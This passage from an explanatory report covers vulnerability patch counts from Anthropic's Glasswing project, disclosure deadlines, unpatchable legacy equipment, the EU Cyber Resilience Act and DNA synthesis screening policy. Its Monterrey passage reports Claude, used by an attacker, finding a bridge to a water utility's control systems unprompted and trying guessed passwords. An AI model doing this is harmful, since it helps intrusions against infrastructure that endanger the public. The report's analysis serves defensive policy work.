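The 629 are findings "patched upstream", which in *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) means that a patch landed after Anthropic sent its report. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two sources and treats the 217 as part of the 629.

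The rest of the ledger fits this explanation. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown of its 7,349 entries: 217 fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The fixed and reported entries total 5,083, very close to the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. About 412 patched findings therefore seem to be listed in the ledger only as reported. One possible reason is that Anthropic reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure window closes, which may be weeks after the patch.

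The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference.

| Fixes | Share of 37,966 candidates | Share of 5,087 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 patched upstream | 1.7% | 12.4% |

VulnCheck compares 217 with all the candidates, most of which nobody had reviewed or sent to a maintainer. That comparison shows how far repair lags behind discovery, but it doesn't measure how well maintainers respond. A better measure of their response is 12.4 percent (629 of 5,087 reports), although 3,225 of those reports were sent without independent checking. Neither the 217 nor the 629 reflects whether users have installed the fixes, so a flaw may be among the 629 while most users still run the vulnerable version.

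### The criticisms

Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* in June that almost none of the flaws had patches, that there was something "fishy" about the data and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Withholding details of an unpatched flaw is reasonable because publishing them would help attackers. The ledger also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't altered it. But a fingerprint can't show that a flaw is serious, and Anthropic has been late with some of the details it promised. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still secret after the 90-day deadline. Anthropic acknowledged in November that it still had overdue reports on serious flaws, and gave the software's maintainers 30 more days.

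VulnCheck's claim that fixes have stalled, with only 15 more since September, is wrong. That figure comes from the ledger, whose labels have hardly changed. The dashboard's count of upstream patches rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 given in Garrity's own September article.

VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is better supported. Among findings in the September ledger with severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2 percent. That rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix as valid. It is therefore a reasonable measure of whether the model finds real bugs, but it overstates how many of them are new and worth fixing.

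Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. This might mean that the flaws are of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them before attackers knew about them. None of these counts includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed quietly in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and, as Cornelißen notes, ended its article with advertising for its products. This may explain the article's tone, but it doesn't make the figures wrong.

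The most serious complaint concerns the burden on maintainers who receive the reports. In October, Anthropic began offering OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings to projects without human review. This removes the delay at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the findings. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Since October 26, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

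Curl and HackerOne, a company that runs rewards for finding flaws, have closed bug-reporting programs altogether. CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closures to backlogs that outgrew the programs' capacity. Such backlogs can make the response share negative in Faghani's model, but nobody has measured whether the extra reports have delayed fixes for the most dangerous flaws.

### Less time in secret

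Coordinated disclosure assumes that a flaw will probably stay secret while maintainers fix it. Anthropic no longer believes this, because it increasingly sees other people or models finding the same bugs. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 for high and critical flaws, and 45 days for others, starting January 1, 2027. Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. The seven-day limit for flaws under active attack will not change.

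In the model, each flaw has its own arrival date, the day attackers learn of it. If they are likely to find it within weeks, a long period of secrecy protects users less and gives maintainers a reason to put off the work. A shorter deadline may then raise the response share, but only where maintainers have time to spare. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, observes that the overdue flaws have gone unfixed past a deadline three times as long as the new one.

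Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows maintainers who are making progress to ask for 14 more days. The company will agree on separate timelines for software that is hard to deploy, including critical infrastructure, and may withhold technical details longer if installing a patch is unusually complex.

Users get less time to patch as well. Verizon's median of 43 days for full patching is just under the old 45-day wait for technical details but longer than the new 30-day one. If organizations don't speed up, many will still have unpatched machines when the details appear. The change may still be right, since attackers can study the patch itself, but part of the burden falls on users, who have no influence over when the patch comes out.

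### New flaws and old ones

AI affects two kinds of exposure in software, which would change differently if the threat arrived earlier. The first recurs because developers keep making mistakes, and each newly discovered flaw leaves users exposed until they install the patch. The second comes from old flaws that have been in code for years and become findable when AI gets good enough, though defenders have to remove each of these only once.

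The average number of flaws open at any time is the rate at which they appear multiplied by how long each stays open. If Verizon's medians are treated as rough averages, an organization that had 11 KEVs a year and took 32 days to fix each had about one open at any time (11 × 32/365). With 16 KEVs a year and 43 days for each, it has about 1.9. The true number is higher because many flaws are never completely fixed, but the calculation shows that moderate increases in both the number of KEVs and the time to fix them can almost double the exposure.

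Suppose 20 new flaws appear each month and each stays open for a month and a half, so that 30 are open at any time. If attackers get a tool for exploiting them six months early, the added exposure is 180 flaw-months, where a flaw-month is one flaw open to attack for one month. The added exposure is the same whether the tool arrives next year or five years later, provided patching doesn't get faster and the number of new flaws each month doesn't change.

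Now suppose there are also 1,000 old flaws, and defenders start removing 50 a month. If attackers can find them from month 15, 250 are left, and the total exposure until the last one is gone is 625 flaw-months. If attackers can find them from month 9, 550 are left and the total is 3,025. Those six months add 2,400 flaw-months, many times the effect on recurring flaws, because most of the old flaws are still there when attackers start finding them.

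Between May and November, maintainers patched only about 100 of Anthropic's reported flaws a month. At that rate, the reports without a known patch would take almost four years to clear, if all were valid and no more arrived. This estimate is too pessimistic for the most important projects, which get attention first, and it leaves out the partners' own software. It also understates the total work, because Anthropic had not yet reported most of its candidate flaws.

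A stronger model can also find old flaws that earlier models missed. After Claude Opus 4.6 had been used to search Firefox, Mythos Preview found far more flaws in it. Defenders may therefore have to clear a new backlog after each large improvement in AI. However, Anthropic expects developers to use such models to catch mistakes before they release their software, which would eventually reduce the number of new flaws too.

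Fixes for old flaws go through the same testing and change windows as fixes for new ones. A Palo Alto Networks release in spring 2026 contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of patches it releases each month to keep growing for some time. A hospital or bank that already needs six weeks to install an urgent patch everywhere will have to schedule these additional patches too.

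## What happens to equipment that cannot be patched?

Most equipment that cannot be patched stays in service, often for years, and its owner has to protect it another way. Much of it is operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, power grids and hospital scanners. The rest includes old office systems that an organization can't yet do without.

A patch may be unavailable because the manufacturer has closed or no longer supports the product. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a common encryption library. As with wolfSSL, manufacturers had to build the repaired library into their own products. Owners of industrial control systems waited weeks for the update, or never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

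Certification is another obstacle. Lee (2026) writes in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* that medical equipment and chemical plant controls are often approved to run only with a defined set of software, so the owner can't simply install a newer version. Other machines, such as the pumps that maintain pressure in a city's water pipes, run day and night, and any change has to wait for a planned stop. For hardware flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown, owners have only workarounds.

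### Old systems in government, hospitals and waterworks

The best records of equipment that cannot be patched cover government computers. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, identifies the 11 federal systems most in need of modernization among 69 that agencies submitted. The 11 are between 23 and 60 years old, and seven run with known security flaws. One, at the Environmental Protection Agency, is 51 years old and uses hardware that manufacturers no longer support. The agency can remove the known flaws only by modernizing the system, which it plans to finish in December 2028, almost three and a half years after the audit. But a system's age is a poor guide to whether it can get patches. A 60-year-old system at the Defense Department still has supported hardware and software, while a 30-year-old one at Homeland Security does not.

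The schedules are long and uncertain. Homeland Security planned to finish in September 2026 and the Department of Agriculture in 2031, while Defense and Energy had no plan. GAO had made a similar list of ten systems in June 2019. By February 2025 agencies had finished three of them, and two others still needed at least five more years, so those two will be finished more than a decade after GAO listed them.

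Keeping old systems is expensive too. The ten on the 2019 list cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2023). The government spends more than $100 billion a year on computing, and typically about 80 percent of that goes to operating and maintaining existing systems. A special fund pays for some replacements, but the savings come late. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that the fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects by June 2025. Eleven of them had saved $13.5 million in total, and 24 were expected to save $1.06 billion eventually.

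Figures this exact are rare for medical equipment. An FDA adviser told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that it is very difficult to say how many outdated devices there are or how old they are, because the data is scattered across hospitals, clinics and patients' homes. In a 2026 survey by RunSafe Security, 28 percent of health care organizations were using devices that the manufacturer no longer supports. Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain* also reports that 44 percent run such devices with known, unpatched flaws, presumably 44 percent of a smaller group, since the figure could not otherwise exceed 28 percent. RunSafe sells security products, and the trade magazine 24x7 reports that it surveyed 551 professionals in the US, the UK and Germany.

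Since March 2023, the FDA has required makers of new medical devices to show that their products are secure and to plan for flaws found later. Healthcare Brew's *Cybersecurity concerns plague medical devices, even in 2025* (2025) notes that the rule doesn't apply to devices already in use. The FDA can act against a manufacturer that leaves a flaw unfixed, according to a GAO audit of device security, but this is little help when the technology is too old to patch. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, concludes that patching probably can't reduce the risk from legacy devices enough. Hospitals don't replace an MRI machine just because its software has a flaw. According to 24x7, they also have to consider the cost and the effect on patients, and some devices are highly specialized.

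Water utilities have made old equipment easier to attack by connecting it to newer devices. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) describes how the computers that control valves and pumps are increasingly linked to internet-enabled devices, which can provide remote access. According to the website Legis1, a water-sector task force found in 2025 that the older equipment often cannot be retrofitted with current security tools. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general assessed 1,062 water systems serving more than 193 million people. WaterISAC's *EPA Report* (2024) states that about a quarter of the systems had weaknesses that could let attackers disrupt service or steal data.

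Many water utilities haven't done the planning that US law requires. The EPA reported in 2024 that more than 70 percent of the systems inspected since September 2023 violated basic rules on assessing risks and preparing for emergencies (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Congressional Research Service also cites a 2026 FBI alert about attackers who disrupted water utilities through internet-connected controllers.

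### Trailing-edge organizations

Murphy and Stone call organizations "trailing-edge" when they rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle with basics such as installing patches quickly. Leading-edge organizations, such as Google, treat attacks as a serious business risk and can change their defenses in time. The difference is partly willingness, so a large and wealthy company can be trailing-edge.

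Neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble. In a UK government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication. Most businesses without these protections have escaped serious attack. Murphy and Stone argue that they escaped because attacks took skilled work and there were far fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable companies. Attackers chose the targets most likely to pay.

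AI makes the gamble worse by making each additional attack easier and less risky. A model can do much of the work and coach people who lacked the skill. It also leaves fewer personal habits and reused tools for investigators to trace, so the threat of arrest deters fewer people. Attackers also need less time. One researcher used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from the published descriptions and the software's change history. An organization that attackers used to ignore can therefore become worth attacking while it is still among the slowest to respond.

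Murphy and Stone expect AI to favor defenders in the long run. But a tool that checks new code does little for software a company installed years ago. Tools that map a network and monitor its traffic would help more, though each company has to fit them to its own mix of old systems and pay for the work.

Murphy and Stone recommend that every such organization keep a complete list of its computers and software, and give one senior person the authority to order security changes. They also advise companies to measure how long patches take to reach every machine, check suppliers' security records before buying, and have AI review the code they write. They think governments should let people sue over data breaches when a company fell below a legal standard of care, subsidize audits for small firms, and invest in defensive technology. Most of this could start at once. For equipment without a patch,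 the list of computers is the most useful of these measures, because an organization has to know a machine exists before it can isolate it.

The main evidence is two attacks from 2017. The WannaCry worm caused more than $4 billion in losses by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Staff at the credit agency Equifax began patching a flaw within days of its announcement but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it two months later and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, internal auditors had told Equifax to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory.

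Both cases show that slow repair can cause serious harm, but not that a shortage of skilled attackers was protecting everyone else. US authorities blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Chinese state hackers for Equifax, and neither government depends on criminals looking for easy money. WannaCry also infected hundreds of thousands of computers but collected only about $250,000 in ransom, so cheap break-ins aren't necessarily profitable. Murphy and Stone concede that Equifax is a single case and can't prove a trend. Their account of why organizations respond slowly is well supported, but their claim that AI would bring many more attackers was still a forecast when they published it in August 2025.

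A later attack supports part of the forecast. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organizations, including the water utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how Claude explored the utility's office network and, without being told to look for industrial equipment, recognized a server that connected the network to the control systems. Claude read the vendor's manuals, listed likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls. The attacker showed no real knowledge of industrial systems, which fits the claim that AI reduces the skill required. But one campaign against government bodies doesn't show that attackers are turning to targets they used to ignore, and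 Dragos says it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure by itself.

Help has reached these organizations later than it reached large technology companies. In May, Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported that suppliers of industrial systems were still waiting for access to Mythos. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had a program to bring Claude to defenders of operational technology through 11 firms. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes OpenAI's $1 billion program of subsidized models, training and support for organizations such as water systems and local governments. These programs may relieve the shortage of expertise, but they don't pay for new equipment such as pumps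 or scanners.

### Protecting a machine without fixing it

An owner who can't patch a machine can still make it harder to reach, or limit the damage if someone does. Security specialists call these measures compensating controls.

Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. A pump controller may need to exchange data with only two or three other computers. Engineers can put it on its own virtual network and give the switches a list of machines allowed to connect, so that an infected laptop in the accounts department can't reach it. This doesn't stop an attacker who takes over one of the permitted machines. In Monterrey, the server that Claude found was a legitimate bridge between the two networks, protected by a single password.

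A firewall in front of the controller can inspect the traffic that segmentation still allows. It compares each message with known attacks and blocks any that match, which Lee calls virtual patching. The firewall's maker can supply a new rule without anyone touching the controller. However, the rules may not catch an attack that exploits an undiscovered flaw, because it may look like ordinary traffic.

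A data diode is a stricter barrier because its hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A power plant can send temperature readings to its head office through a diode, but nobody can send a command back through the same link. The diode doesn't protect against an infected USB stick or a contractor's laptop inside the plant. It also rules out remote maintenance over that link, which tempts people to go around it. Lee warns that staff set up a temporary wireless or remote connection to get a job done and then leave it in place. The same thing happens to systems that are supposed to have no outside connection.

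Manual fallback can keep a service going after a successful break-in. If the control computers fail, operators at a waterworks open and close valves by hand, and nurses set doses without the hospital network. This does nothing about stolen data, and it requires enough trained people on site. WaterISAC's *GAO Report* (2026) lists workforce shortages among the water sector's continuing problems, so a utility with a manual plan may not have enough staff to carry it out during a long outage.

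Some of these protections take far less time than replacement. In 2025 the EPA worked with 277 water systems to remove 350 vulnerabilities, through measures such as better authentication and stricter access controls, according to WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* (2026). That was about one vulnerability per system, and probably an easy one to fix. Segmenting a whole hospital is a larger job, and the separation is hard to maintain on complex clinical networks, according to Healthcare Innovation. But even a two-year project would finish well before many of the replacements on GAO's list.

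Suppose attackers can already exploit a system that its owner will replace in 41 months, the time between GAO's audit and the EPA's planned date. Without other protection, the system is fully exposed until then. If the owner installs controls after 5 months and they stop 80 percent of attacks, total exposure falls by 70 percent, to the equivalent of 12.2 months of full exposure (5 + 0.2 × 36). Once the controls are in place, a threat that arrives six months sooner adds the equivalent of 1.2 months of full exposure instead of six.

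The 80 percent figure is an assumption, and it may not hold over time. The machine behind the barrier is as vulnerable as before, and researchers keep finding new flaws in it. An attacker who finds one forgotten connection can exploit all of those flaws. AI is good at finding such connections, as it showed in Monterrey. Dragos therefore recommends that utilities also monitor traffic inside their control networks. An owner who installs a firewall and then neglects it may lose most of the benefit long before the machine is replaced.

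### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Compensating controls protect equipment that is already old. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Union adopted in October 2024, is meant to keep new products from becoming unpatchable so soon. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU, from cameras to industrial controllers. The law and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page set out a long timetable.

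| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 15, 2022 | The Commission proposes the law |
| December 10, 2024 | The law enters into force |
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products begin to apply |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| December 11, 2026 | Member states should have enough assessment bodies |
| October 30, 2027 | More of the technical standards are due |
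| December 11, 2027 | The law applies in full |
| December 11, 2030 | The Commission's first review is due |

More than five years will pass between the proposal of the Cyber Resilience Act and its full application. Companies need some of that time to redesign products, and the assessment bodies have to be set up. Even so, some standards are due only six weeks before the final deadline. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duty began on schedule.

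Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that the law rests on assumptions that AI has made false. The Commission published its proposal about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the drafters assumed that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale, that attacks are rare enough to notice, and that repairs can keep pace with discovery. The law can cope with more flaws because it lets manufacturers deal with the most dangerous ones first, but Mayoral-Vilches thinks it can't cope with the failure of the other assumptions. A manufacturer has to repeat the conformity assessment only after a substantial change to the product, yet an unchanged camera can become easy to attack because AI has become better at finding flaws.

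In a data set of 3,549 flaws and their exploits, the median time before attackers had a working exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. These figures probably overstate the danger to a typical product. The data set leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited, and if the years refer to when each flaw became public, it also leaves out recent flaws whose exploits haven't appeared yet. The trend is still bad for any product that gets updates only a few times a year.

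Mayoral-Vilches proposes that AI agents test and defend products continuously, and that the law require a new assessment when attackers' abilities change substantially. In tests on two robots, such an agent and other defenses cut the attacker's success from 79 to 14 percent on a humanoid and from 75 to 8 percent on a lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops this kind of defense, so independent tests would be more convincing. The paper acknowledges that a defensive agent also gives attackers another target.

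The law partly addresses this criticism, because the manufacturer's duties continue after the assessment before sale. During a support period, the manufacturer must keep its risk assessment up to date and fix flaws "without delay", including flaws nobody knew about at the time of sale. The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. A controller that factories normally keep for twenty years should therefore get much longer support than the minimum, though this will depend on enforcement.

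Buyers will also see the end date of support before they pay, which is information that owners of older equipment often lack. A utility can therefore budget for the replacement from the start. Security updates must stay available for at least ten years after release, and a manufacturer that is closing down must warn its users. None of this requires predicting what AI will be able to do. Faster attackers make the duty to provide updates more valuable, even if updates alone won't be enough.

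The law does much less for equipment already in use. Products that reach the market before December 11, 2027 are exempt from most of it unless someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty still covers these products, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this duty continues after support ends, although the duty to fix flaws does not. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 made old products easier to maintain. A manufacturer that substantially modifies part of an old product has to bring only that part up to the new standard, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, and some replacements for a whole product may count as exempt spare parts. This spares owners some expensive repairs but may also keep old designs in use longer.

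Coverage will therefore grow only as fast as owners replace their equipment. If they replace 5 percent of their industrial controllers each year, the law will cover 10 percent of the controllers in use by December 2029, two years after it applies in full, and half by the end of 2037. If a threat arrives in December 2029 instead of June 2030, almost nine in ten controllers will be outside the law during those six months. Some manufacturers will probably comply before the deadline, but an earlier threat won't make a factory's existing controllers wear out sooner.

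## Why is DNA synthesis screening still incomplete after two decades?

DNA suppliers have had software for spotting dangerous orders since the early 2000s, but most governments still don't require them to use it. A supplier that does screen bears a cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The EU's rules for connected products take full effect only as old equipment wears out, but screening has no such constraint and has been delayed mostly by government inaction.

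A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a company that builds the DNA chemically and ships it. Synthesis screening adds two checks before shipping. Software compares the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and an expert examines any match. The company also checks whether the customer is real and has a plausible use for the material. Both checks are necessary because a vaccine developer may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

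IFP says that it and its research partners examined more than 200 other points at which someone might stop a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and that none looked as promising as synthetic DNA. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it shows who the customer is and what they want, whereas an order for pipettes shows very little. The market is also small enough to regulate, since roughly 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA. The same research found that controlling stocks of live pathogens is comparably important, so screening DNA orders isn't enough on its own.

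### From poliovirus to voluntary guidance

In 2002, three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, write that the result didn't surprise specialists. But it changed the policy debate because it showed that published sequence data and commercially available DNA were enough to make the virus without a natural sample. One supplier, Blue Heron Biotech, was already testing screening software.

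Congress's first law on DNA synthesis, passed in December 2004, made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by at least 25 years in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used as a smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order might make them party to a felony. Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, partly to lobby for better-designed rules.

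In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That December, a US government advisory board recommended mandatory common screening standards and proposed that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that complied. The board also warned that scientists disagreed about how to define a dangerous sequence, which made a regulation hard to write. An interagency group that met from June 2007 preferred voluntary guidance, because the government could update it easily and wouldn't need to set up a regulator.

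Suppliers disagreed among themselves about cost. In 2009 two of the largest proposed a fully automatic check against a chosen list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep updating. It would have been faster and cheaper than having experts review the matches, but critics said it would miss more, and the companies withdrew the proposal within months. The US health department, HHS, issued its voluntary guidance in October 2010, eight years after the poliovirus paper.

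HHS said it would review the guidance regularly, but no concerted review began until 2018, and that one lapsed after a few meetings. The review restarted in August 2020 with a public request for comments. A draft followed in April 2022 and the final version in October 2023, so the first revision took thirteen years. Epstein and colleagues don't explain why the 2018 review lapsed. Voluntary guidance has no statutory deadline, so HHS could leave it unrevised without breaking a rule.

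The technology changed a good deal in those years. In January 2018, for example, a Canadian group published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists had thought too large and complicated to synthesize. The 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA, and only sequences from organisms that the law already regulated. The 2023 version, still only a recommendation, added RNA and single-stranded DNA, shortened the sequences that screening should detect from 200 letters to 50, and included laboratories, resellers and makers of synthesis machines. HHS's *SynNA Guidance 2023* (2023) also recommends expanding screening to all sequences known to make an organism harmful, as knowledge and methods improve.

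State governments didn't fill the gap. A 2021 Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day. An industry group argued for a single federal rule instead of a patchwork of state rules, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. In 2022, California passed a milder law that requires one of its public university systems to write purchasing guidance.

### A requirement that lasted nine days

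President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made the guidance a condition of federal funding. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, under which funding agencies would impose the condition within 180 days, by late October. After comments from scientists and companies, OSTP published a final version in September and moved the date to April 26, 2025.

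Suppliers only had to declare that they complied. The order had told NIST, the standards agency, to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to develop tests, but neither had finished when President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. On May 5, nine days after the funding condition was due to begin, he signed an order on biological research that called for a stricter policy by August and a plan for privately funded buyers by November.

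Neither appeared on time, and researchers didn't know which rules to follow. Epstein and colleagues interpret the May order as rescinding the 2024 framework, but in a notice on its HHS web page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR said only that agencies would revise or replace it. Some researchers thought the voluntary 2023 guidance was back in effect, and others thought the framework had replaced it for good.

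The White House published the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of coverage in *Science*, agencies will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it will take full effect in October 2027. That is about 29 months later than the date in the 2024 framework and almost 21 years after the advisory board first proposed the funding condition.

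### What the new policy requires

The new policy is stricter than the one it replaces. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Washington security nonprofit NTI, explains that anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

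NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both the software and the suppliers by posing as a malicious customer. This replaces the self-declaration of 2024, which some evidence suggests was too weak. In a test published in May 2024, Edison and colleagues at MIT placed disguised orders connected with the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill them. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, objected that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and had screened them correctly. That is a fair objection to using the test to measure what a stranger could buy. IFP, whose authors took part in one unpublished study and reviewed two others, says those studies also found screening inadequate, but outsiders can't check this.

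Researchers who violate the requirements can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university. Compliance also falls under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells to both covered and private customers may screen everybody because one procedure is simpler than two, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. The policy's stated hope is that screening will extend to all orders, but it provides no means of achieving this. A future president can also change the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, told *Science* that NIST has a lot to do in little time and that its funding is uncertain.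 If NIST hasn't verified any software by next autumn, the October date may slip as earlier dates did.

### Congress and other countries

Two bills would cover private buyers. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar on January 29, went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The House bill, introduced on August 31, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. In mid-November, NTI was still urging the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. A narrower bill to support NIST's work on standards has gone further, moving from the House to the Senate in July, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

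Passing a law would start another delay, because the Senate bill gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to issue regulations, according to CongressDocket, a site that summarizes bills. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the rules would be due in March 2028, and suppliers would need time to comply after that. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters, and the opposition doesn't come mainly from industry. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, blame a Congress that passes very few laws and committees that compete for authority.

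The European Union may be the first to require screening. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make it compulsory for every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027. Britain's guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary, like the similar American guidance of 2023. New Zealand has a bill that would require screening, but it has stalled in a dispute over its unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. China has no national requirement, although large suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and say they screen.

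Screening coverage depends heavily on China. IFP estimates that 33 percent of the companies selling gene-length DNA are Chinese, 25 percent are American and 11 percent are based in the EU. If the US and the EU both required screening and every company there complied, the laws would cover 36 percent of suppliers. Adding China would raise that to 69 percent. Covering any of the remaining 31 percent would require action by other countries or voluntary screening by companies.

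A count of companies may understate the effect of American rules, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for 30 to 40 percent of worldwide purchases, and they think a rule for the whole US market could plausibly affect about half of all orders. One German supplier, for example, told IFP that it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. The current policy affects a smaller share of orders than a market-wide rule would, because it applies only to purchases made with federal money.

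### Why suppliers don't screen voluntarily

Software is a small part of the cost of screening. SecureDNA, a project begun at MIT in 2019, and IBBIS, an international nonprofit launched in 2024, both offer free screening. Checking customers costs more because someone has to look up their institutions, publications and any sanctions against them. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while AI assistance cut this to $1.18. A gene typically costs between $70 and $210, so if a new customer orders only one, a human check could use up 7 to 20 percent of the revenue.

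In a competitive market, even the small cost of screening matters. Synthetic DNA gets cheaper every year, but the expert time needed for screening doesn't, so screening takes a growing share of the price. A supplier that skips it can charge less or deliver sooner. If a customer made a weapon, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA to its maker without good records, so a careless supplier might never face the consequences. Nobody is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so a company can easily regard the risk as someone else's responsibility.

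Preventing a pandemic benefits everyone, but suppliers and their customers would pay much of the cost of screening. A British analysis cited by IFP estimated that compulsory screening would return £3.50 to society for each £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies a cost of about £60 million a year. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed probability of an attack, which nobody can measure. Even if the analysis is right, a company that screened while its competitors did not could lose money.

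A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found widespread compliance with the voluntary 2010 guidance, and by 2024 most large suppliers screened their orders, though smaller ones did so inconsistently. The report also suggested that a federal funding condition would give companies a strong reason to comply, because federally funded scientists were a large share of their customers. Ten years later, the government still had no such condition in force.

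One obstacle has been scientific. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous. Companies therefore had no agreed list beyond the organisms already controlled by law, and they flagged different things. An industry group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has since classified more than 1.1 million sequences. IFP calls its work ready for regulators to adopt, while Epstein and colleagues point out that the consortium has yet to issue a standard. But some suppliers fail to check even for well-known pathogens, which uncertainty about borderline sequences doesn't explain.

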